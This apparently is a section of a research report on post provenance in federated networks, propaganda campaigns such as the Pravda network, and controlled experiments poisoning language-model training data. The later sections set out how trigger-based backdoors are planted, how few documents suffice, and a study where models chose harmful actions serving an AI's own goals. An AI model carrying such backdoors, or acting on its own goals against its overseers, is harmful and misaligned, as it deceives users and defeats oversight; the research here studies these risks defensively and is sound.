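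A post's signature can still break when the post is placed inside another, as in a quotation. In the SocialHub discussion of *FEP-8b32*, a developer working on Mastodon explained that the usual ways of processing the outer message can change the exact form of the inner one, which makes its signature invalid. The developer had hoped to use signed inner objects to show that people had agreed to be quoted, but found no good solution in the proposal's recommended format.

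Checking a signed post requires the author's public key, which on the fediverse is normally kept on the author's server. If the server closes, anyone who did not save the key can no longer check the signature. Nostr avoids this problem because the author's public key is also the account's identity and appears in every message, so a saved message can be checked years later without any other data.

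### Domain names and badges

A valid signature alone doesn't tell a reader whether an account belongs to a newspaper or an impostor. Bluesky's handles help because they are domain names. The owner of a domain can use it as a handle by publishing the account's DID in the domain's DNS records or at a fixed address on its website. Bluesky suggests that newsrooms give their journalists handles such as @name.newsroom.com.

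Software has to check both that the domain leads to the DID and that the DID's document names the domain. The did:plc registry does not check names, so any account can claim any handle there. A successful check shows authority over the domain only "at a point in time", according to the AT Protocol specification. Domains expire and change owners. The registry records which handles an account has claimed over the years, but not whether each claim was valid, so a researcher cannot use it to confirm who controlled a name in 2024.

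Bluesky (2025) reported that more than 270,000 accounts had linked a domain by April 2025. That equals about 1 percent of the 25 million accounts whose posts Chou and colleagues collected that August. Engadget's *Bluesky is getting blue checkmarks and an official verification system* reported that critics often found domain handles too complicated and too weak against impersonation. A misleading domain can pass the technical check as easily as a genuine one.

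Bluesky therefore added badges that month. It puts a blue badge on accounts it considers "authentic and notable" and lets selected organisations, called Trusted Verifiers, issue badges too. *The New York Times*, for example, can verify its own journalists. Bluesky's moderators review these decisions, and readers can tap a badge to see who granted it. A badge is better evidence of identity than a domain that nobody recognises, but it depends on the judgement of Bluesky and its chosen verifiers. Most people are not notable, so readers can infer very little about an account from the absence of a badge.

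Mastodon handles end in the server's domain name. If a newspaper runs its own server and gives accounts only to staff, a handle there is evidence that the account holder works for the newspaper. A handle on a large public server shows only that someone opened an account there.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A post's signature shows which account published it, but not who wrote it. In March 2026 the IETF approved a working group to standardise the AT Protocol's repositories. The group's charter, *Authenticated Transfer (atp)*, lists "attribution to the accounts that published the content" among its aims. An account can belong to a person, a company or a program, and the signature is the same in each case. A person can also paste in text written by someone else or by a chatbot.

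One person can run a hundred accounts, each with its own DID and valid signatures, so the number of accounts in a coordinated campaign does not show how many people are behind it. Signing keys are little help in counting them. The DID PLC specification allows many accounts to share a signing key, which could mean that one person owns them all or only that they have the same host. Accounts with different keys may also belong to the same person.

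A signed statement can also be false. Ana's first post about the library had a valid signature but gave the wrong closing time. Signatures protect well against a collector who alters posts or invents them in someone else's name, but not against an account's owner who publishes planted text, because that text did come from the account.

### How a corpus loses the evidence

Web crawlers usually don't collect the signature. A Bluesky web page shows a post, its author and its date, but the signed root is in the repository, which a crawler doesn't need to request to get the text. A Mastodon page also omits the signature used when one server delivers the post to another. Some collectors who use the protocol's data instead of web pages don't get signatures either. Jetstream, Bluesky's simplified stream, left them out when it launched in 2024.

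Extraction software may then remove the author's name and the date as clutter. Suppose the town library also posts about its Saturday hours, from an account with the library's domain as its handle. On the web, readers can see which post is the library's and which is Ana's. A corpus that keeps only the text would contain two conflicting closing times, with no record of which one the library posted.

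Removing duplicates can discard more evidence. If twenty accounts post the same sentence, the corpus may keep one copy with no record of the other nineteen. If the surviving copy came from Carla's server, its address may not lead back to Ana's server.

Some corpora, including C4 and FineWeb, store each page's web address with its text. The address of a Mastodon or Bluesky post usually includes the author's handle, which lets a corpus builder trace the post, at least until the handle changes or the page disappears. But developers normally train a model on the text alone, so the model has no direct way to connect a post with its source.

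### What a dataset would have to keep

The information worth keeping depends on what later users need to check. For Bluesky posts, it would include the following:

| To find out | The dataset needs |
|---|---|
| Which posts came from the same account | The DID, or a consistent code that replaces it |
| Whether anyone has altered a post | The original record, its chain of hashes, the signed root and the public key |
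| When the post existed | The collection date, as well as the date its author gave |
| Whether the author has deleted it | The post's address, which includes the DID |
| Whether the account controlled its domain handle | The result and date of a check made at the time |

The original record has to stay unchanged. Removing a link or correcting the spacing changes the hash, so the builder needs to store the cleaned text separately from the signed version. To save space, the builder could check every signature during collection and keep only the results, but later users would have to trust the builder.

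For fediverse posts, the builder could run a server and save each delivery with its signature and the sender's public key. Servers don't normally keep these, and the method doesn't work for pages a crawler has already collected. Saving a post's integrity proof would be simpler, where one exists.

### Proof against deletion and anonymity

Better provenance makes it harder for authors to disown posts they have deleted. When Ana deletes a Bluesky post, her repository keeps no trace of it. But anyone who saved the record, its chain of hashes and the signed root can still prove that her account published it. If they had only a screenshot, she could claim it was fake.

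Barrett and nightpool describe a fediverse practice that preserves this ability to deny. A server can change a user's key without telling followers, which makes old signatures harder to verify and gives the user "plausible deniability of past activities". The practice is much less effective on Bluesky because past keys remain available in the public did:plc registry. Related concerns came up in the debate over FEP-8b32, and silverpill later added a privacy section covering private data exposure and key changes.

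The registry also weakens pseudonyms. It permanently stores the handles an account has claimed, even after the owner deactivates the identity, though it contains no email or IP addresses. DID PLC warns that this handle history could expose someone who switches between a known name and a pseudonym. Anyone with a dataset that includes DIDs can use them to look up that history.

Removing the DIDs would protect authors from this, but it would also make deletions harder to honour. Even with them, the builder must rely on what a host reports about an account, because AT Protocol services do not authenticate account status.

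A builder could replace each DID with a random code and keep private the list that links codes to accounts. Users of the dataset could then group posts by account, and the builder could still find and delete Ana's. Under the GDPR, the posts would remain personal data for anyone able to link the codes back to people. Users of the dataset also couldn't check Bluesky's signatures, because the signed root contains the DID that the code replaces.

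## Who has pushed coordinated content through these networks, and was any aimed at AI?

One person can control many accounts with valid signatures, so detecting coordinated content requires other methods. Federated networks are particularly vulnerable to such content because anyone may run a server, many servers let people sign up without review, and each administrator decides what to remove. Some administrators are volunteers with little time for moderation, and others have abandoned their servers but left them running.

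Fediverse administrators can suspend accounts, limit how fast they post, require approval for new ones, or block another server entirely. They also share lists of servers to block. But a block protects only people on the server that imposes it, and other servers still receive the blocked server's posts.

The AT Protocol has more points where someone can intervene. In *AT Moderation Architecture*, Bryan Newbold, a protocol engineer at Bluesky, describes escalating responses to spam. A moderation service can label a small amount of unwanted promotion and let users decide whether to see it. For larger amounts, the account's host or the AppView can take down the account. If the spam starts to strain the network, a relay can stop passing on the account's posts, and it can refuse to connect to a PDS that exists mainly for abuse. Newbold also expects hosts to set reasonable rate limits.

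A takedown by a host affects every app the account holder uses, while a label affects only the apps that apply it. The Bluesky developer pfrazee was surprised to find that Bluesky had been carrying out all its account suspensions at the host level, so a suspension for behaviour on Bluesky could also lock someone out of unrelated apps. The company is moving most suspensions to labels. But labels leave posts in the author's repository, so a collector who ignores the labels will also get the spam.

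Nobody can close a Nostr account, because it is only a pair of keys. Each relay decides which messages to accept, and some charge a fee or require the sender's device to do a small calculation first. No operator sees the whole network, so one relay's spam count is a poor guide to spam on other relays.

### The spam waves of 2024

When spammers registered large numbers of Mastodon accounts in May 2023, Renaud Chaput, who worked on Mastodon's infrastructure, told KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that servers with fewer staff might be easy targets. Another wave hit such servers in February 2024. According to Sunny Garden (2024), a Mastodon server's newsletter, the wave began on 16 February and lasted almost a week. The spammers appeared to be young people in Japan who had fallen out with another group on the chat service Discord.

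Earlier attacks had targeted large servers such as mastodon.social. This one used small and even abandoned servers with open registration, according to TechRadar's *Mastodon is being hit with an increasing number of spam attacks*. Most people may not have noticed it. *Spammy Saturday* (Smith, 2024) cites an informal poll of roughly a thousand people in which 6 percent had received the spam, including Smith, who got a lot of it.

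Mastodon responded by closing registration by default in version 4.2.8. It also added a feature that stops new sign-ups on servers that nobody seems to be managing.

A similar wave of spam followed on 8 October, again apparently because of a quarrel between young people in Japan. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, counted fewer than a hundred servers sending it, most of them running Misskey (*Coordinated Community Response Mitigates Fediverse Spam Attack*, 2024). The spam reached hundreds of thousands of people, including some on Bluesky through bridges between the networks.

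In February, moderators spent much of their effort blocking a growing list of servers. In October, they contacted the operators of the affected servers instead of trying to warn some 30,000 others. After 24 hours, only ten servers were still sending spam, and six of those had nobody in charge. Within 48 hours, the volunteers had stopped almost all of the spam. Nothing suggests that either wave was related to AI.

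### Pro-Russian accounts on Mastodon

Volunteers have had less success against propaganda. IFTAS's *Coordinated Pro-Russian Propaganda Network Targeting ActivityPub and ATProto Services* (2025) describes a group of accounts that IFTAS has tracked on Mastodon since September 2025. Some impersonate news organisations such as BBC News and Euronews, and many link to pro-Russian Telegram channels. A bridge copies their posts to Bluesky, where the posts appear to come from many independent sources. Antibot4Navalny, a group that studies Russian bots, had noticed the same accounts there.

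IFTAS had found 571 accounts by 25 October 2025, more than 1,400 by mid-January 2026 and 2,500 by 17 April, when the number was growing faster than before. Better detection may explain part of the increase. By January, IFTAS had stopped reporting accounts one by one because it took too long.

Some administrators did not respond to IFTAS's reports or refused to remove the accounts. When a reader asked how a decentralised system would react to such an attack, IFTAS answered, "Not very well." It estimated that roughly 40 percent of the known accounts were still online, and that only about 5 percent of servers had blocked the unmanaged servers that hosted many of them. The spam of October 2024 had given administrators an urgent reason to act because it set off notifications for huge numbers of people, whereas a propaganda account with few followers may bother nobody on its own server.

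IFTAS believes these accounts may be connected to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that many researchers think is aimed at AI. IFTAS has not published proof of the link. Even if the same people ran both, that would not show they meant the Mastodon posts for AI models.

### Influence operations on Bluesky

Bluesky can remove such accounts more easily because it hosts most of the network's users. In its transparency report for 2025, Bluesky (2026) reported removing 3,619 accounts for suspected influence operations, which are coordinated campaigns that hide who is behind them. It linked most of the accounts to foreign states, including Russia. The true number is probably higher, because Bluesky's spam systems may have removed others without identifying their purpose.

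Ordinary abuse is far more common than influence operations. Bluesky took down 2.08 million accounts that year, and fewer than one in 500 belonged to identified influence operations. Users reported spam 2.49 million times, and Bluesky applied about 762,000 spam labels, nearly all automatically. Bluesky can act against bridged posts on its own network, but it described them as an emerging problem for detection and for working out who is responsible.

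In April 2026, fake news reports began to appear on the hijacked Bluesky accounts of journalists, professors and others, according to The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Many of the reports were about France or Armenia. Researchers at Clemson University attributed the campaign to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under Western sanctions, and to an operation called Matryoshka. Ben Gilbert, an economist, didn't know his account had posted a video until a reporter contacted him. Bluesky removed as many as a couple of thousand posts.

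A hijacked account passes most of the checks that readers rely on, because it has a real history and perhaps a badge, and its posts have valid signatures. Even so, Bluesky's safety team said that these posts averaged only 50 views before removal, according to Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* (2026). Joseph Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, said that sophistication isn't the same as impact.

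Bluesky removed 4,907 accounts linked to state-backed activity between the start of 2026 and late May. It called this roughly double the previous year's pace, but the published totals show a roughly threefold increase, from about 300 accounts a month in 2025 to nearly 1,000 a month in 2026.

The known motives for Matryoshka involve human readers. Its operators seem to want fact-checkers to spread its claims by debunking them, and Russian news outlets cite the fake posts as if they came from the West. Low view counts would matter less to someone who wanted to shape training data, since a program recording the firehose collects a post whether or not anyone reads it. But there is no evidence that Matryoshka's operators were trying to influence training data.

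### How Bluesky compares with centralised platforms

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports an experiment on Bluesky and six centralised platforms. Between September and November 2025, the researchers bought fake likes, comments, shares, views and followers for their own non-political posts, then recorded what each platform removed. Their employer, the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia, has run such experiments since 2019.

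| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement remaining after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% (83% elsewhere in the study) |

Bluesky was slightly better than average at removing fake accounts, but all the fake engagement was still there after four weeks. On the Russian network VKontakte, engagement from deleted accounts stayed visible, and the same may have happened on Bluesky. Bluesky eventually removed all the accounts the researchers had created to publish their test posts. It also came second, after Facebook, in removing fake accounts the researchers reported, although no platform removed more than a quarter of them.

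These results don't suggest that Bluesky is unusually easy or hard to manipulate. They are only loosely relevant to training data, because likes and followers add no text to a corpus. The experiment did not include Mastodon or any other fediverse service, where results would depend heavily on the server.

### The Pravda network

The best-known campaign that researchers believe is aimed at AI, the Pravda network, uses ordinary websites. The French government agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. The network started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and is unrelated to the older Pravda.ru. Its sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. By early 2025 it had about 150 domains aimed at 49 countries.

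The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or more than 3.6 million a year. Hardly anyone seemed to read them. One of the English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The non-profit concluded that the sites were probably meant to influence AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

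NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) presents influencing AI as the confirmed purpose of the Pravda sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, points to a talk in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American who produces Russian propaganda. He told officials that by pushing Russian narratives, "we can actually change worldwide AI." The talk shows that at least one propagandist had the idea, but Viginum found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers the Pravda sites, not Dougan. The case that the sites target AI rests mainly on their combination of huge output and tiny audience. That makes AI a plausible target, but it could also be the result of a wasteful project judged by the number of articles it publishes.

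### Live search and training

A chatbot can repeat a claim from a Pravda site either because its model learned the claim in training or because the chatbot found it on the web while answering. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) explains the second process, called retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches for documents that match the user's question and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them without any change to its weights.

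Social media posts can affect answers this way too. In May 2024, Google's AI search summaries suggested putting glue in pizza sauce, apparently because the system had found an old joke on Reddit. Google could fix this without retraining a model.

A company that learns of a propaganda site can immediately block it from its chatbot's searches, but blocking the site does not remove propaganda the model has already learned in training. Publication dates can help show whether a chatbot got the material from search or from training. A model cannot have learned from an article published after its training data was collected, so a chatbot that cites one must have used live search.

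### What NewsGuard found

NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked each chatbot about each claim in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. This gave 450 answers.

The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33.55 percent of the answers, debunked them in 48.22 percent, and gave no real answer in 18.22 percent. One claim was that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, which had never been available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots repeated it as fact.

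Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles that contained false claims. One chatbot cited an article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results, so it almost certainly found the article through live search. When an answer repeated a claim without citing a source, the audit could not show where the chatbot had got it.

### The reply

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) criticised NewsGuard's audit for not publishing all its prompts and for using some designed to get around safety measures. The paper also argued that the audit did not separate answers that endorsed a false claim from those that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard did count an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution.

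In their own test on 22 April 2025, researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots from two locations, four times each, for a total of 416 answers. Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known false claims, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites. Twenty-one answers (5 percent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8 percent) cited a Pravda site, but only four of these used it to support the claim.

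All 34 came from the NewsGuard prompts and the prompts about obscure stories, and none from the well-known claims, which reputable news organisations had already debunked. The researchers took this as evidence of "data voids", topics on which a search finds few reliable sources. They would have expected citations across all kinds of prompt if Pravda had changed the chatbots more generally. They also noted that Pravda translates material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, while a campaign designed to exploit data voids would presumably concentrate on neglected topics.

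The study has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. Repeating 13 prompts 32 times gives much less variety than the total of 416 suggests. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5 percent of its answers, well above the average. The researchers could not completely rule out invented answers or deliberate targeting of data voids. AI companies may also have blocked some Pravda sites in the weeks after NewsGuard's audit.

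The two explanations are compatible. In Lawfare, a NewsGuard editor attributes some failures to deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems but accepts that others are unintended results of propaganda spreading through obscure sites. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be deliberately targeting data voids. A chatbot that finds only Pravda's version of a story may repeat it whatever Pravda's operators intended.

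Later audits also found very different rates. The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers that five models gave about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned group founded by the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, 31 percent used them without naming their source, and 52 percent refuted them. Demos was particularly concerned about false material that reached chatbots through live search.

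*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the non-profit Global Disinformation Index (GDI), found much higher rates in October 2026. GDI chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage and examined 128 answers from each of two models. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 percent of its answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71 percent.

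The audits asked different questions and scored the answers differently, so the rise from 5 percent to 70 percent is not a trend. GDI deliberately tested chatbots where they were most likely to fail. Its result supports the data-void explanation and shows that newer models still have the problem. None of these rates estimates how often an ordinary user would see such an answer, since most people don't ask about obscure Russian propaganda.

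### Has propaganda changed trained models?

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, looked for propaganda in training data. It found that Common Crawl's archive held 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those 40,000 pages are only 0.002 percent of the roughly two billion in a single monthly crawl, but Pravda's share would be much larger among pages about the subjects it covers.

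The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, the opening of known articles to see whether it would continue them word for word. They could not test Pravda properly because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles. But the model reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article in which RT, the Russian state broadcaster, made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023.

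The same test found no memorised text from Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or the model may have learned from them without memorising the text. A page can therefore be in Common Crawl without leaving a detectable trace in a model. DFRLab also found text from a Chinese state broadcaster's press release in the model.

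DFRLab's tests support the claim that at least one major model had memorised some state propaganda. DFRLab went further than this evidence when it concluded that propaganda had "already" compromised training data. A model that can complete an RT article does not necessarily present the article's claims as true when asked about them.

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that state media can affect what models say. The study compared CulturaX, an open multilingual training corpus, with text that the Chinese government had scripted or coordinated. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the total. That is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent.

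When the researchers trained an open model further on such text, its answers became more favourable to the Chinese government. They could not repeat this experiment on commercial models, so they asked those models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human raters, who did not know which answer was which, judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's government in 75.3 percent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models were more favourable to governments when asked in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Other differences between the countries could explain part of this correlation.

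The researchers originally tested commercial models in 2023 and 2024. One of them, Solomon Messing (who writes as solomonmg), later found that newer models completed phrases from state media substantially more often.

Languages with little text online are more exposed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) introduces a dataset of 118 million state media articles and finds that state media make up as much as 17.8 percent of the web data in Uyghur. State media can reach such a share without being aimed at AI, because governments publish enormous amounts of text for human readers over many years, and much of it ends up in corpora.

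Some model builders have started to filter their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded Pravda's sites and other domains under EU sanctions.

No public case appears to show that posts on Mastodon, Bluesky, Lemmy or Nostr have altered a trained model. Researchers have altered models with planted text in controlled experiments, but they chose the training data themselves. The nearest thing to a campaign to influence AI through federated posts is the activity of the accounts that IFTAS tracked, which have a suspected link to Pravda, but nobody has traced their posts into a model. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because outsiders cannot search most AI companies' private training data, and a small effect would be hard to notice.

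### Nonsense published in protest

Some website owners want AI models to learn from bad text, or at least to waste the time of crawlers that ignore robots.txt. In January 2025, Ars Technica reported on free software that leads such crawlers through an endless series of generated pages, which can contain meaningless text. One developer, Gergely Nagy, told Ars Technica that crawler traffic to his own website had dropped sharply after he began using such a program. Two months later, Cloudflare introduced a similar defence for its customers. It filled the pages with real scientific facts unrelated to the customer's site, because it did not want to spread misinformation.

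In January 2026, The Register reported on a more hostile project. Its anonymous organisers, some of whom reportedly worked for American AI companies, asked website owners to give crawlers flawed material to damage the models trained on it.

There is some evidence that these methods affect crawlers, but apparently none that protest text has made a commercial model worse. Ordinary quality filters remove a lot of meaningless text. A corpus builder can also drop a website that suddenly seems to have millions of pages.

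One example of deliberate nonsense on the fediverse is aimed at statistics rather than language models. In 2025, amid complaints about crawlers that counted servers and their users without checking robots.txt, GoToSocial added an option to report random numbers of users and posts. The false counts can distort a directory such as FediDB, but they don't change the text of posts that a language model might be trained on.

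## How much planted text does it take to change a model?

There is no known real-world case, so the most direct evidence about planted text comes from controlled experiments. Researchers add known text to a training corpus, train a model on it, and compare that model with one that never saw the text. They can vary the amount of text to find out how much it takes to change the model's behaviour.

Many of these experiments create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. Because the model otherwise behaves normally, ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Other experiments use no trigger and try to change a model's answers on a subject in general. The amount of text required depends heavily on which behaviour the researchers want to produce.

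### The assumption of a fixed share

Until late 2025, researchers who studied poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the corpus. At 0.1 percent, an attacker would need a billion tokens of planted text in a corpus of a trillion, and ten billion in a corpus of ten trillion. Larger models learn from larger corpora, so they would be harder to poison under this assumption.

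Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used that figure of 0.1 percent in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens from Dolma. They then turned these text predictors into chatbots through post-training, first on examples of helpful and safe answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers. The planted text was only in the pretraining data, so any effect that remained after post-training had survived training on clean data.

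The researchers tested four behaviours separately:

| Behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Persisted, for up to 100% of test prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Persisted, and was stronger in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase |
| Favouring one product, or a false answer, in specific comparisons | No | Persisted |

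The researchers also tested smaller shares of planted text for gibberish, the easiest behaviour to produce, and found a clear effect from 0.001 percent of the corpus upwards. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as coherently as clean ones.

These experiments could not show whether the share or the absolute amount of planted text mattered, because every model was trained on a corpus of the same size. A share of 0.001 percent, for example, was always a million tokens.

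### 250 documents at every size tested

A year later, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each corpus had about 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

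The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total, on corpora of 6 to 260 billion tokens.

The planted text was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. To measure gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which comes from the same error that training tries to reduce:

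perplexity = exp(average of −log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability of each token in the output. If every token had a probability of one in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success because the text was noticeably worse by that point.

Poisoning succeeded at every model size with 250 documents but at none with 100. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in every model trained on 250 or more poisoned documents. In charts published by Anthropic, the increase with 250 documents was about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 520 for the others. With 500 documents, it was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

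The poisoned documents had an average of 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. In a corpus of *D* tokens, their share is

share = (250 × 1,680) / *D* = 420,000 / *D*

The amount of planted text stays the same as the corpus grows, so its share falls. The last column of the table below shows how many documents of the same length would make up 0.1 percent of each corpus.

| Model weights | Corpus tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
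|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The 250 documents had at least as much effect on the largest model as on the smallest, even though their share of the training data was about 22 times as high for the smallest. This suggests that the share did not determine success.

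Model size and corpus size changed together in that comparison, so a larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples could have made up for the extra clean text. The models trained on half and double the usual amount of text help to rule this out. The backdoor appeared in the model with 600 million weights after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, whether the corpus had 6 billion or 24 billion tokens.

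The results are also consistent with those of Zhang and colleagues when both are measured in tokens. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with about 168,000 planted tokens and succeeded with 420,000. In the earlier study, the gibberish effect was clear at a million tokens but not at 100,000, the next smaller amount tested. The planted texts differed, so the close match may be partly luck.

The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* concluded that poisoning "could be more feasible than previously believed". Anthropic described the behaviours as "low-stakes" and said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

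### Language switching and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. To save computing power, they took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion weights and continued its pretraining with poisoned text mixed in. They varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1 to 5 percent. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the share.

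The team then trained some of these models on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor gradually weakened, and the rate depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed. A model exposed to planted text early in training may therefore lose some of the effect by the end.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. They got the same result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

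*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) replicated the finding for a harmful action by an AI agent. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and no run with fewer than 750 succeeded. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reported other fine-tuning experiments on small models, in which adding clean, contrasting examples could even strengthen a backdoor, although a minimum number of poisoned examples was still needed.

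These fine-tuning results are less relevant to public posts than the pretraining results are, because the researchers controlled the examples. Someone whose post ends up in a fine-tuning dataset doesn't control which task it illustrates or which answer goes with it.

### Why 250 documents might not change a belief

Clean text does little to counteract a backdoor that produces gibberish, however large the corpus, because almost none of that text involves the trigger. A false claim about a real subject has to compete with everything else in the corpus on that subject. If the corpus doubles in size, the number of pages that contradict the claim may double too. In that case, the planted text's share of the text on the subject could matter more than the number of planted pages.

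This explanation is plausible, but Souly and colleagues did not test it, because neither of the behaviours they studied in pretraining involved a belief. In this research, a model "believes" a claim if it consistently answers as though the claim were true.

Zhang and colleagues changed models' preferences and factual answers without a trigger, using planted text that made up 0.1 percent of the corpus, or 100 million tokens. The planted text covered 100 comparisons, such as which of two printer brands is better. Their test was fairly easy to pass because a model only had to give a higher probability to a sentence favouring the planted answer than to one favouring the alternative. A model can do that without bringing up the planted answer in conversation. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) shifted similar preferences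 with planted text that made up 0.001 to 0.1 percent of the corpus, but larger models kept less of the effect after learning to follow instructions.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, examined how deeply a model can hold such a belief. For each of 24 false claims, they fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion weights on 40,000 documents supporting the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests included tasks where the model would have to apply the claim without a reminder, such as writing software for a smart oven. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and had a second model argue against the claim over several turns.

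Plausible claims usually survived these challenges, but claims that contradicted basic knowledge held up less well. A model trained on a false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

The researchers chose to use 40,000 documents, which was not the minimum required. These documents made up half of the fine-tuning data, which the model was trained on after its ordinary training. The experiment shows that text can give a model a fairly robust false belief, but it does not show that a few hundred posts among billions of pages would do so.

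### Text about how AI behaves

A large amount of planted text can also have a small effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave worse after training on stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights and added about 5.5 billion tokens of such text to one model's corpus, roughly 1 percent of the total. That is around 13,000 times as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment.

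The researchers then gave the models situations and had them choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one that would serve an AI's own goals. The added text raised the rate of harmful choices from 45 to 51 percent in situations like those in the text. In situations based on other sources, the rate was 40 percent with or without it. After post-training, the model trained on the added text made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary model, though some other training schedules left a lasting increase.

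The same amount of text about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect. It reduced harmful choices from 45 to 9 percent, and the improvement lasted through post-training. The amount of text was therefore a poor guide to how much a model would change. The subject matter, the direction of the change and the later training all made a difference.

### Why it might not defeat safety training

Souly and colleagues got a model to comply with harmful requests by putting poisoned examples in its fine-tuning data. Their pretraining experiments with 250 documents only made models produce gibberish, and they did not test whether that effect would survive realistic post-training.

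Zhang and colleagues planted text in pretraining data to make models comply with harmful requests, but 0.1 percent of the corpus was not enough. Only 0.001 percent was enough to make models produce gibberish after a particular phrase, and that behavior persisted through post-training. Post-training may explain the difference, since it teaches models to refuse harmful requests but may include nothing that discourages the gibberish.

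That failure does not prove that safety training always removes this kind of backdoor. With the trigger present, the models often produced broken text instead of refusing or giving a useful answer, so the planted text had changed them in some way. Zhang and colleagues suspected that their models had too little training to learn such a complex response. A more capable model might learn it.

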